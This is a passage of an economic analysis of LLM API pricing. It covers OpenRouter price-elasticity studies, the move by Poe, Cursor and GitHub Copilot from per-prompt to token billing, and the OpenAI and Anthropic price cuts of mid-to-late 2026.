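log(tokens) = β × log(price) + effects of speed, waiting time and maximum prompt length + fixed effects

The number β is the price elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% higher price. The fixed effects remove differences that would confuse the comparison. With a fixed effect for each model, for instance, the estimate no longer mixes strong models with weak ones. Borri and colleagues later repeated the exercise with OpenRouter's detailed records:

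| What the estimate compares | Demirer and colleagues | Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All models and hosts on the same day | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| The same, after removing lasting differences between models | −1.08 | −1.17 |
| Changes at one host, relative to other hosts of the same model that day | −1.11 | +0.28, not significant |

At an elasticity of −1.1, a host whose price is 10% lower sells about 12% more tokens, so its revenue stays about the same. Both studies find a response of about this size within models, more than 15 times as strong as the one in the comparison by Aubakirova and colleagues. Both also find that the response looks weaker when strong and weak models are mixed.

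Some of this response comes from OpenRouter's software. Demirer and colleagues warn that their data include requests for which OpenRouter chose the host. Under its default rule, a host with a share s of the requests gains about 2 × (1 − s) percent more requests for each 1% price cut. A host with 45% of the requests would therefore show an elasticity of −1.1 even if no customer looked at prices. Requests from customers who choose their own host would weaken the effect.

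The third row, which uses only changes over time at each host, is harder to explain. The two studies disagree here, because the uncertainty range for Borri and colleagues' figure, roughly −0.4 to +1.0, excludes the earlier estimate of −1.11. The default rule alone should produce a negative number, so much of the traffic may come from customers who choose a specific host.

Hosts also do not change prices at random. If a host raises its price when demand is growing, or cuts it when customers are leaving, the data will show a weaker response to price than the true one. Both studies also use the list price of fresh input, which agents pay on a shrinking share of their text, and the later study covers a longer period in which cached input became common. Comparisons across hosts therefore give good evidence that customers respond strongly to price differences between hosts, but day-to-day changes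 at a single host give poor evidence of this.

### Why hosts compete on price more than models do

A customer can move to another host of the same model by changing one setting, and OpenRouter will also do it automatically. Moving to another model can change the answers, so a company has to test its prompts again and may find that the new model is worse for its purpose. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an early look at OpenRouter data, found that some new models took customers from existing ones while others mostly brought in new use. Demirer and colleagues saw the same thing. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet drew its use mainly from older Sonnets and barely affected other companies' models.

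Zhang and colleagues tracked leading models' share of OpenRouter's revenue after release. The median model lost half its share in twelve weeks. About four-fifths of the loss went to newer models from rival companies, and price competition accounted for almost none of it.

If five hosts sell the same model at $1 per million tokens, OpenRouter's default rule sends each a fifth of the requests. If one cuts its price to $0.90, its share rises from 20% to 23.6%, and its revenue rises by 6%. The other four then have a reason to follow. Once all five charge $0.90, each has a fifth of the requests again. If the lower price increases total use of the model by 3%, every host earns about 7% less than it did at $1.

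The only seller of a closed model has no rival host to take requests from. If it cuts its price by 10% and use rises by 3%, it immediately loses about 7% of its revenue. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues found that hosts on OpenRouter changed the price of an open-weight model in 10.5% of weeks, weighted by use, while sellers of closed models did so in 0.9%.

Hosts compete, but they still charge different prices for the same model, with an 8.8-fold range for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the difference is the price of faster service. Some customers also stick with one host because they trust it with their data or because it works well enough, and never check the others.

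### Tokens and dollars

Measured in tokens, open-weight models are nearly as popular on OpenRouter as closed ones, but they bring in much less money. These are Borri and colleagues' figures for the week of 13 April 2026:

| | Share of tokens | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 48.4% | 15.3% |
| Closed models | 51.6% | 84.7% |

These shares imply that customers paid on average about five times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same score on standard tests. They suggest that the tests miss some of what makes closed models useful, or that buyers value open-weight models less because of brand, privacy or weaker customer support.

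Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% at the start of 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% in December, according to Demirer and colleagues. They attribute the decline to popular closed models such as xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Aubakirova and colleagues put the share at about a third in late 2025.

Between January 2024 and April 2026, the market became less concentrated among the companies that make the models when measured in tokens, but more concentrated when measured in dollars. Borri and colleagues found that a standard index of concentration, measured in dollars, rose by 72%, to about the level of a market with three equal sellers. Much of the activity on OpenRouter is in cheap models with many hosts, while most of the money goes to a few companies with closed models.

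### Who uses OpenRouter

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens. Its customers are mostly app developers, often at young companies, and nearly half of the tokens it sorts by subject go to programming. Role-play, in which people write stories with a model or talk to an invented character, accounted for about 15% in late 2025. More than half of OpenRouter's use comes from outside the United States.

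OpenRouter's data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's buyers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and ability, because they chose a service that makes switching easy. Seven in ten accounts use models from at least two companies. Demirer and colleagues found less switching in Microsoft Azure's records, which cover more established firms. Over half of Azure customers used a single model in any given month, and most of the others did more than 90% of their work on one. A price cut would therefore probably win fewer tokens from a large company that has built its software around one model than from OpenRouter's buyers.

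## How Poe, Cursor and GitHub Copilot charged by the prompt

OpenRouter passes on each host's token prices, so its customers learn the cost of a request only after it has run. Poe, Cursor and GitHub Copilot also sell access to many companies' models, but they began by charging a monthly fee, either for a set number of prompts or for a balance that each prompt reduced by a known amount. Poe is a chat app from the question-and-answer site Quora. Cursor is an editor for writing code with AI, and GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant from GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code. Cursor switched its individual plans to token prices in June 2025, and GitHub did the same with Copilot in June 2026. Poe still charges in points, but a message's price can now depend on the work it takes.

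### One price and a multiplier for each model

A seller that charges by the prompt usually sets a base price and gives each model a multiplier:

price of a prompt = base price × multiplier

Cursor and GitHub both sold extra requests at 4 cents each. At that base price, a prompt to a model with a multiplier of 2 costs 8 cents, and one to a small model with a multiplier of 0.25 costs 1 cent. The multiplier accounts for differences in what models cost the seller per token. The price does not depend on the length of the question or the answer.

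Charging by the prompt appeals to users because they know the price before they ask. Someone with 500 requests a month can count them, and a company can work out what 20 developers will cost without understanding tokens. A new tokenizer or long hidden reasoning does not change the bill.

The seller's cost varies far more than the price. At GPT-6.2 Sol's rates, a question with 5,000 input tokens and a 500-token answer costs

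5,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 + 500 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.010 + $0.005 = $0.015.

A prompt such as "find out why the tests fail and fix it" may start an agent run instead. The 100-step run described earlier sends 10.1 million input tokens, of which 9.9 million are cache reads. If storing new text costs 1.25 times the input price, as it does at Anthropic, the input costs

200,000 × $2.50 / 1,000,000 + 9,900,000 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 = $0.50 + $0.99 = $1.49.

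That is about 100 times the cost of the question, before counting the model's output. The same multiplier applies to both because each is one prompt to the same model.

### Why a flat price attracts the most expensive work

A platform that charges 4 cents a prompt earns 2.5 cents on the question and loses $1.45 on the agent run. It breaks even if about one prompt in 59 starts such a run. Suppose the share rises to 5%. The average prompt now costs the platform

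0.95 × $0.015 + 0.05 × $1.49 = $0.089,

and it has to more than double its price to cover that. At 8.9 cents, people who only ask questions are paying six times what their questions cost, and some of them will leave for a service that charges by the token. If half of them go, agent runs make up 9.5% of the remaining prompts and the average cost rises to 15.5 cents. Each increase drives away more of the cheap users and keeps the expensive ones. Economists call this adverse selection, and it is best known from insurance, where a single premium appeals most to the people who expect to claim.

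Charging by the prompt also changes how existing users work. If ten small jobs cost 40 cents as ten prompts and 4 cents as one, users have a reason to combine them. The pricing gives them no reason to clear an old conversation before starting a new task, even though the model rereads all of it at every step. A higher multiplier would not help, because it raises the price of a short question and a long agent run by the same factor.

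A seller can keep a flat price per prompt by capping the length of the conversation, slowing down heavy users, or moving them to a cheaper model once they have used their allowance. Cursor and GitHub did some of this before they stopped charging by the prompt.

### Poe's points

Poe sells its subscribers points to spend on more than 200 models, according to the billing software company Metronome. Each model or program on the platform, which Poe calls a bot, has its own cost in points per message, according to Techlomedia's *Quora’s Poe Chatbot Now Offers a Budget-Friendly $5 Subscription Plan* (2025). The same number of points therefore buys fewer messages to an expensive bot than to a cheap one.

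A Poe point has no fixed price in dollars. *Poe expands subscription options* (Fla, 2024) reported in November that $99.99 a month bought up to 5 million points, or 2 cents per 1,000. *All Poe Plans & Pricing*, a third-party list from CostBench dated June 2026, gives 660,000 points for $19.99 and 1.65 million for $49.99. Both work out at about 3 cents per 1,000, about 50% more than under the 2024 plan. Whether messages became more expensive also depends on how many points each model used at the two dates. To compare Poe with a token price, a buyer needs both the price of a point and the number of points per message, and Poe can change either.

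The cheapest plan on CostBench's list costs $4.99 a month for 10,000 points a day. A subscriber who uses them all gets about 300,000 points a month at 1.7 cents per 1,000, a much lower price per point than on the larger plans. But if unused points expire each day, a subscriber who uses fewer than about 5,500 a day pays more per point than on the $19.99 plan.

Poe also lets people build their own bots and charge for them. In April 2024, it began letting makers in the United States set a price per message in points, as Voicebot reported in *Poe Rolls Out ‘Price Per Message’ Generative AI Chatbot Monetization*. Poe advised them to start with a price that covered their costs and to raise it later if people used the bot. When a bot calls a model that is already on Poe, Poe covers the cost automatically, according to its *How we cover your costs*. Makers who run a model elsewhere can recover the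 cost through payouts. They can set a flat rate per message or have their bot's code calculate the payout from the cost of each answer.

A bot creator who runs an outside model and charges a flat rate has the same problem as the platform, on a smaller scale. Poe addressed this in 2025 by allowing prices to vary within a bot. Hennerkes explains in *Server bot creators can define and explain variable pricing for their bots* that the bot first asks Poe to authorise a cost, which checks that the user is willing to spend enough points before the expensive work starts. When the work is done, the bot captures the actual cost. A petrol station does much the same when it reserves an amount on a driver's card and then charges for the fuel pumped.

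According to Poe's *Server Bots*, bot makers can state these amounts in thousandths of a US cent. If a maker expects an answer to cost at most 5 cents, the bot authorises 5,000 units before the model runs. If the answer then costs 2.4 cents, the bot captures 2,400. If Poe converted dollars at the price of points in the $19.99 plan, the user would approve about 1,650 points and pay about 790.

The user now gets an estimate in advance instead of an exact price. Makers can add a short label to their bot, such as Hennerkes's example of "100+ points". This label gives only the minimum, so the user bears the risk of a higher cost. A longer rate card can explain how the cost builds up.

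Conversation length affected the cost even before this change. The plans that Fla described included a setting that saves points by limiting how much of the earlier conversation Poe sends to the model, which would save nothing if every message to a bot had the same price. Poe's interface for software, described in Poe's *Usage API*, records the cost of each query, which is mainly useful when costs vary. Poe has therefore moved a long way towards charging for tokens, though users still see prices in points. Makers can still choose a flat price per message, but then they or Poe pay for the long ones.

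### Cursor's switch in June 2025

Until June 2025, Cursor's $20 Pro plan included 500 fast requests a month. Cursor's *Request-Based Pricing (Legacy)* defines a request as one message, including the code Cursor sends with it and the model's response. A message to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two requests. After using all 500, people could pay 4 cents for each extra request or continue without limit in a slow queue, according to Cursor's *Plans & Usage* in May 2025.

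On 16 June 2025, Cursor replaced the 500 requests with $20 of usage at the model makers' token prices. It also offered unlimited use of Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model based on available capacity. Cursor explained in *Clarifying Our Pricing* (2025) that it made the change because newer models can use more tokens on longer tasks, and the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones, although most users' costs had stayed fairly constant.

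The same post estimates how many requests $20 would cover at the median number of tokens. This makes it possible to compare the two plans:

| Model | Requests per month, old plan | Median requests for $20, new plan | Cost of a median request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 250 | 225 | 8.9 cents |
| Gemini | 500 | 550 | 3.6 cents |
| GPT-4.1 | 500 | 650 | 3.1 cents |

Cursor's pricing change made little difference to someone whose requests were all of median length, and users of Gemini and GPT-4.1 gained slightly. The old rule that Sonnet counted double was close to the real cost of typical requests, since a median Sonnet request cost 2.4 times as much as a median Gemini request, but it was too low for long ones. If a hard Sonnet request cost ten times as much as the median Sonnet request, $20 would pay for about 22 of them, compared with 250 under the old plan.

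Cursor said the vast majority of Pro users did not run out of their included usage. Those who did were often surprised. One user posted that Cursor had charged $71 for a single day of Sonnet 4 (Dataconomy, 2025). At the median cost per request, $71 covers about 800 requests, so the user had probably been running an agent on long tasks. Willison thought many people had expected Cursor to cut them off after 500 requests, as before, and did not realise they were running up a bill.

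Cursor added to the confusion by calling the included usage "rate limits" when it was a monthly credit, and by not making clear that "unlimited" applied only to Auto. It revised its announcement on 30 June. On 4 July it apologised and offered full refunds of unexpected charges since 16 June.

The refunds did not settle every complaint. An annual subscriber objected on Cursor's forum, under the title *Clarifying Cursor Pro Pricing*, that 500 fast requests and unlimited slow ones had become $20 of usage partway through a year already paid for. Some customers returned to the old plan. They kept the slow queue but could no longer buy extra requests at 4 cents each, as Cursor's staff explained in *Pricing Megathread and Q&A*. Those extra requests may have been the most valuable part of the plan for heavy users, because a 4-cent request could start a task that cost Cursor a dollar.

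Cursor still lets some customers pay by the request until their next renewal. These customers can use most models with a maximum context of between 200,000 and 300,000 tokens. Longer contexts require Max Mode, which Cursor bills at the model's token price plus 20%. According to the November 2026 version of Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, these customers also need Max Mode for all the Claude 5 models, even the inexpensive Haiku 5.5. The flat price therefore covers only models and prompts whose cost Cursor can predict reasonably well.

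### Cursor's terms in November 2026

In early 2026, Cursor split the included usage into two pools. One was a generous pool for Auto and Cursor's own Composer model, and the other was for other companies' models, which Cursor charged at their makers' API prices. Auto, which Cursor had called unlimited the previous summer, now had a limit too.

By August 2026 Cursor belonged to SpaceX, and in October its plans became part of a combined subscription with the chatbot Grok and the social network X. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) lists plans at $8, $30, $100 and $200 a month, each with a weekly pool of usage for the Grok and Composer models. Only the plans from $30 up offer other companies' models, and subscribers pay the API list price for these from the first request, using prepaid credit. Existing Cursor subscribers can keep their old plans, which have two monthly pools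 of usage.

A new subscriber who prefers Claude therefore gets no Claude usage for the monthly fee, whereas in July 2025 the $20 plan included $20 of it. The likely reason is that Cursor's own models cost it far less to run than other companies' models. Cursor has to pay other companies for every token, while an extra request to its own models may use hardware it already pays for that would otherwise be idle.

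The price page does not list the dollar value of the weekly pool. The $30 plan has four times the usage of the $8 plan, the $100 plan 15 times and the $200 plan 50 times. The $200 plan therefore gives twice as much usage per dollar as the $8 plan. Heavy users got a similar deal in 2025, when Cursor sold 20 times the usage of its $20 plan for $200. Willison expected such plans to lock customers in, since few developers could justify paying for two of them.

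Once the pool is empty, Cursor also charges for its own models by the token. Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens, half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, but its cache reads cost $0.50 per million, compared with $0.20 for Opus 5.5. Input for the 100-step run would cost $5.35 on Grok 4.7, $2.98 on Opus 5.5 and $2.08 on Composer 2.5.

On Teams and Enterprise plans, Cursor adds a fee of $0.25 per million tokens, including cached tokens, for using other companies' models. The fee is much lower than Opus 5.5's $4 input price, but higher than the $0.20 Anthropic charges for cache reads, which make up 98% of the tokens in a long run. On the 100-step run, the fee is $2.53, which raises the input cost on Opus 5.5 by 85% and is more than the entire $1.49 input cost on Sonnet 5.5. Cursor exempts models whose cache reads always cost less than $0.10 per million tokens, which includes Haiku 5.5 but not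 Sonnet 5.5, whose cache reads cost exactly $0.10.

Buying through Cursor also carries the risk that a model supplier will withdraw. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it would end its contract to supply Cursor, citing its experience with Elon Musk's companies breaking contracts, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Reece (2026) pointed out in *More on Cursor* that customers who enter their own OpenAI access key could carry on, paying OpenAI by the token. In late November, Cursor's price page still listed OpenAI as a supplier.

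### GitHub Copilot's premium requests

GitHub used a similar system for Copilot until the end of May 2026. Each interaction with a model counted as one premium request times that model's multiplier, according to GitHub's *What changed with Copilot billing (legacy)*, so one question to a model with a multiplier of 10 would use ten premium requests. Every plan had a monthly allowance, and customers who used it up could buy more requests at 4 cents each or keep working with a cheaper model.

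Premium requests suited a product that answered short questions in an editor, but by 2026 developers were giving Copilot tasks that an agent worked on for hours. GitHub announced the end of premium requests on 27 April, according to *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026). In the announcement, GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same, and that it had absorbed much of the rising cost but could not continue to do so. The previous week, it had tightened limits on individual plans and stopped selling Business plans online to keep the service reliable until the change.

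### From requests to credits

Since 1 June 2026, Copilot has charged in AI Credits, each worth one US cent. Copilot counts the input, output and cached tokens of each request, multiplies them by the model's published API rates and deducts the total from the customer's credits. At GPT-6.2 Sol's rates, the question above uses 1.5 credits and the input of the agent run uses 149. Copilot no longer uses multipliers, because the token rates already account for the difference between models.

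Monthly prices stayed the same, and GitHub at first planned to include credits worth exactly the price of each plan. It then gave most customers more:

| Plan | Monthly price | Credits announced in April | Credits in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $15 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $70 |
| Max | $100 | None, plan not yet announced | $200 |
| Business, per user | $19 | $19 | $30 |
| Enterprise, per user | $39 | $39 | $70 |

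The August figures for individuals come from ChangeRadar's *GitHub Copilot*, which tracks GitHub's plans page and lists the extra credits as a separate "flex" allotment. For companies, the extra credits were a promotion for the first three months. When it ended, the included credits fell by 37% on Business and 44% on Enterprise while subscription prices stayed the same, according to calculations in DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026). Since then, companies have paid the full list price for their tokens, while a Max subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays half.

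Copilot's code completions, which suggest the rest of a line as the developer types, still do not use credits on any plan, and neither do its suggestions for the next edit. These features run constantly and in short bursts, and charging for each suggestion would probably discourage people from using them. Code review, by contrast, now uses credits for the model and also minutes of GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs.

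A company can pool its users' credits. Ten Business users have 19,000 credits a month, so if nine of them use 1,000 each, the tenth can use 10,000 at no extra charge. With separate allowances of 1,900 each, the tenth would have to buy 8,100 credits for $81 while the others left 8,100 unused. Pooling lets light users subsidise heavy ones again, but within one company, which pays for both and can see who uses what. According to GitHub (2026), administrators can also set a budget for each person, which limits that person's total credit use, not only the extra spending.

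Annual subscribers could stay on premium requests until their plan expired, but GitHub raised the model multipliers for them on 1 June, so their allowance covered fewer prompts to any model whose multiplier went up. They could also cancel for a partial refund, or switch to a monthly plan and receive credits for the remaining value.

### What happened to the bills

The day after the change, Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) reported that some users had used up a month's credits in less than a day. GitHub had let customers preview the effect, and its *Preparing for your move to usage-based billing* explained how to download a report of past use. Some users posted estimates from GitHub's tool that ran to thousands of dollars a month. Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* described an ongoing discussion on GitHub's forum in which many customers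 complained.

A round-up on nocode.tech collected cases of heavy credit use. David Ramel, who writes for Visual Studio Magazine, used 1,227 of his 1,500 monthly credits on the first day, mostly because an agent meant to format text went wrong. One subscriber spent 822 credits, or $8.22, on a single request. Another used 3,707 credits on four agent sessions in one day, an average of $9.27 per session. A customer who had upgraded to the $100 Max plan used its 20,000 credits, worth $200, in under 24 hours.

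Increases of this size are plausible. In June, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.50 for cache reads, so the input for a 100-step run came to $6.20. A customer who had paid 4 cents for that prompt would see the price rise 155-fold. With a multiplier of 10, the prompt would have cost 40 cents and the increase would be about 15-fold. The short question could become cheaper or more expensive, depending on the model. At GPT-6.2 Sol's rates it costs 1.5 cents, less than half the old price of an extra request.

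The posts are poor evidence about the typical customer, because people whose bills hardly changed have no reason to post. The estimates from GitHub's tool also overstate future bills, because they apply the new prices to work that people did when additional steps were free. Someone who sees that a session costs $9 can clear the history sooner, choose a cheaper model or do the job by hand. A user who projected a bill of $750 from old habits will probably spend less, and will also get less done with Copilot.

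GitHub tightened its payment terms in the following months. Customers who used more than their included credits had been able to set a budget and pay at the end of the month, although GitHub reserved the right to limit how much an individual could run up. GitHub (2026) announced on 28 August that companies paying by card or PayPal would have to pay for each seat before its user got access, and might have to pay for additional use before continuing. It also said it would vet new accounts more strictly. A seller that bills for tokens after they are used is lending its customers money, and an account running agents can build up a large debt over a weekend.

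### What users lose when the flat price ends

Heavy users lose the most money under token prices, because they now pay for usage that lighter users and the company used to cover. All users also lose, among other things, an automatic limit on their spending. A developer who ran out of requests at Cursor or Copilot used to get slower answers or a weaker model at no extra charge. With credits, the developer has to stop or pay. Copilot no longer offers a fallback model, and Cursor's subscribers can wait for the weekly reset, buy credit or upgrade.

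Customers may also pay more because of settings they have never looked at. In the same August announcement, GitHub said it would change the default effort setting for Copilot's code reviews from Lite to Balanced on 28 September. Customers who wanted to keep Lite had to select it before then. If the higher setting makes the model reason for longer, as the names imply, a customer who does nothing pays more for each review. When GitHub charged a fixed number of requests per interaction, it paid for the extra reasoning itself, so it had a reason to keep the default low. It has less reason to do so now that customers pay for that reasoning.

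Reece, an app developer, thinks token pricing is unsustainable because nobody can tell in advance whether a new feature will be nearly free or expensive. He would prefer a flat subscription that works with any tool, and compares it to Netflix, which charges the same whether someone watches two shows a week or 20. He concedes that AI costs much more per use than streaming, but expects the gap to narrow as prices fall.

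Cheaper tokens would not remove a second difference from Netflix. A Netflix subscriber can watch for at most 24 hours a day, which limits the cost of serving even the heaviest viewer, but a developer can start ten agents at once and leave them running overnight. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the input for the 100-step run would cost 15 cents instead of $1.49, still more than the 4 cents charged for a prompt. Many users would also start longer runs. At the lower price, the input for a 400-step run would cost about $1.80, more than the original run, because cache reads grow with the square of the number of steps.

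## The price cuts of June to November 2026

Tokens became much cheaper soon after Copilot's customers began paying for them. Between late June and November 2026, OpenAI cut the output price of its everyday model, Sol, from $30 to $10 per million tokens, and that of its smallest model, Luna, from $6 to $0.50. Anthropic cut the input and output prices of its Opus and Fable models by 20% and the price of their cache reads by 60% to 80%. Both companies said their models had become cheaper to run, but they were also competing with each other and with Chinese sellers.

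### The sequence of cuts

*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) gives a timeline compiled from the companies' announcements up to the end of September. The November prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. All prices are per million tokens.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cache read | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 | New model at the price of GPT-5.5 |
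| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 | New small model |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 | New model at the price of Opus 4.8 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | Same model, 80% cheaper |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 | Same model, temporary cut |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 | Cache reads 75% cheaper than on Fable 5 |
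| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | New top model |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | Successor at half the August price |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | Successor at half the July price or less |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | Successor, 20% cheaper, reads 60% cheaper |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | Cache reads halved |
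| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 | Successor, 20% cheaper |

By 21 November, OpenAI's price list also had GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, the same as Fable 5.2.

OpenAI cut the prices of two models that customers were already using, Luna in July and Sol in August. The other cuts came with new models, which may be smaller or more efficient than the ones they replaced.

The cost of running agents fell by more than input and output prices did. In the 100-step run described earlier, the input cost $6.20 on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and $1.49 on GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of September. On Anthropic's top model, it cost $12.40 with Fable 5, $4.98 with Fable 5.1 and $3.98 with Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same input and output prices, but the run's input cost two and a half times as much on Astra because its cache reads were more expensive.

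Reads are 98% of the input tokens in the 100-step run but 80% of the input cost on Fable 5, so Fable 5.1's cheaper reads cut the input cost by 60%. If the model also wrote 500 tokens a step, the whole run became about 50% cheaper. Woolf estimates that the cheaper reads lowered the cost of using the model by 70% to 75%, because reads make up 96% to 99% of an agent's tokens, but this treats their share of the tokens as their share of the bill.

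### Did serving costs fall that far?

OpenAI gave two figures in OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of Luna's 80% cut. Working under human direction, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chips, and this helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If these are separate gains and both apply to Luna, the cost of a Luna token fell to

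0.80 / 1.15 = 0.70

of its earlier level, a saving of 30%. The price fell to 0.20 of its earlier level. Other savings, a thinner margin or a decision to sell at a loss must account for the rest.

The price changes across the three GPT-5.6 models are also hard to explain by a shared fall in costs. The 20% saving apparently refers to Sol, but OpenAI did not change Sol's price that day. It cut the price of Terra, the middle model, by 20%, to $2 and $12, and the price of Luna by 80%. Better shared software would probably have lowered the cost of all three by more similar proportions.

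Luna had been on sale for only five weeks, at first to a small group of partners. If its serving cost fell by 30%, the July price covers that cost only if the cost at launch was no more than 0.20 / 0.70 = 29% of the launch price. Luna's launch margin would then have been at least 71%, before training costs. Such a margin is possible, since DeepSeek's 2025 figures implied 84.5% for a seller that collected the full price on every token. If Luna's margin was that high, OpenAI could cut the price by 80% mostly by giving up profit.

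A lower price can also reduce the cost per token if it brings in enough requests to fill half-empty batches. OpenAI needed to sell five times as many Luna tokens to keep its revenue from the model unchanged. But a company of its size probably had fairly full batches already, and additional requests then reduce the cost per token very little.

OpenAI attributed the lower prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna to improvements in inference (running the models) and caching. It told Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, that the new prices were permanent. Better caching does little to explain why fresh input became cheaper, because customers already pay a lower rate for cached tokens, and the remaining fresh tokens take as much work to process as before. A cheaper design or faster software could explain the cut, but because these are new models, outsiders cannot compare their costs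 with those of the old ones.

Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5", without giving an amount. A 20% price cut on a new model needs only a modest saving in compute, so this explanation is more plausible than OpenAI's for Luna. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the total saving for customers at 40% on typical workloads, partly because the model uses fewer tokens. A customer who doesn't use the cache saves 20% from the lower prices and would need 25% fewer tokens to save 40% (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). In the 100-step run, the lower prices alone reduce input costs by 52%.

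### Competition between the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly set identical prices. GPT-6 Astra launched at the $10 and $50 that Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1, and GPT-6 Sol at the $2 and $10 of Claude Sonnet 5. In November each company's top model cost $8 and $40. A week after Opus 5.5 came out with cache reads at 5% of the input price, OpenAI adopted the same percentage for GPT-6.1 Sol. The companies have different models and machines, so their costs are unlikely to match to the dollar, and each probably considered the other's prices when setting its own.

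The timing of the announcements is weaker evidence. The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, 90 minutes after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. OpenAI could hardly have set its prices and prepared a launch in that time. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that OpenAI's release compared its models with Opus 5 and the Fable models, which suggests that OpenAI had prepared the release before it saw Opus 5.5. OpenAI may have timed the launch in response to Anthropic, but it had probably set the prices earlier.

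Customers were also looking for ways to spend less. Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that business customers were worried about their AI bills when Anthropic launched Opus 5 in July with a choice of low, medium or high effort. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) linked the cheaper American models to customers switching to Chinese sellers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

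Luna's main competitor at the low end was DeepSeek. OpenAI published a chart of quality against cost per task alongside the July price cut. Woolf notes that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on that chart at its old price. In September, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, pointed out at a Goldman Sachs conference that Luna had become cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

DeepSeek's August price increase eased the pressure, but OpenAI still halved Luna's price in September. Some models were still cheaper. In Franzen's price comparison, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, and Meta offered a "Contributor" version of its Muse Spark model at $0.10 and $0.20. The example request cost 0.12 cents on Luna, 0.08 on MiMo and 0.06 on Muse Spark.

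Estimates of how many customers moved to Chinese models depend on whose customers are counted. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to AI companies. DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from less than 1% in April to a quarter in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Google's share fell the most, from nearly 40% to 11%, while OpenAI's rose slightly in July. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software to American businesses, found that only 3.6% of them used open-weight or Chinese models. Vercel counts tokens, mostly from developers whose software is already in use, while Ramp counts companies, so a few heavy users could account for much of the difference.

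Vercel concludes that buyers decide what level of model a task needs, then choose by price within that level. The July cuts fit that conclusion. Luna, which competed directly with DeepSeek, became 80% cheaper, while Sol, which competed with Opus, stayed at the same price. Sol's price came down in August, four weeks after Anthropic launched Opus 5 with output that cost $5 less per million tokens.

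### What profit margins could show

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after serving costs, would help separate the two explanations. A model that sells for $10 per million tokens and costs $4 to serve has a margin of 60%. If the seller halves the price because the cost has halved, the margin stays at 60%, but if it does so to match a rival while the cost stays the same, the margin falls to 20%.

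A company-wide margin would be hard to interpret because it also changes when customers move between models. If a seller earns a margin of 70% on its large model and 30% on its small one, and customers who used only the large model move half of their spending to the small one, the overall margin falls from 70% to 50% with no change in prices or costs. A good test needs margins for the same model before and after a price cut, which sellers rarely publish.

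Investors disagree about whether the cheapest tokens are profitable. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a third-quarter analyst note, asserts that the lowest prices in the market are below serving cost and that private lenders cover the difference. PitchBook expected Anthropic's share-sale filing in October to raise the question of how long this could last. If PitchBook is right, some of the low prices will rise when the lending stops. Erdil's 2024 figures, however, suggested that independent hosts were covering their costs, with thin margins.

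Later prices will also provide evidence of why a price was cut. A cut that comes from lower costs can last after a rival raises its prices or runs short of machines, while a cut made to win customers is more likely to end once the seller has them. OpenAI's August price for GPT-5.6 Sol was a promotion with an end date, while its GPT-6 prices had no end date.

### What customers paid

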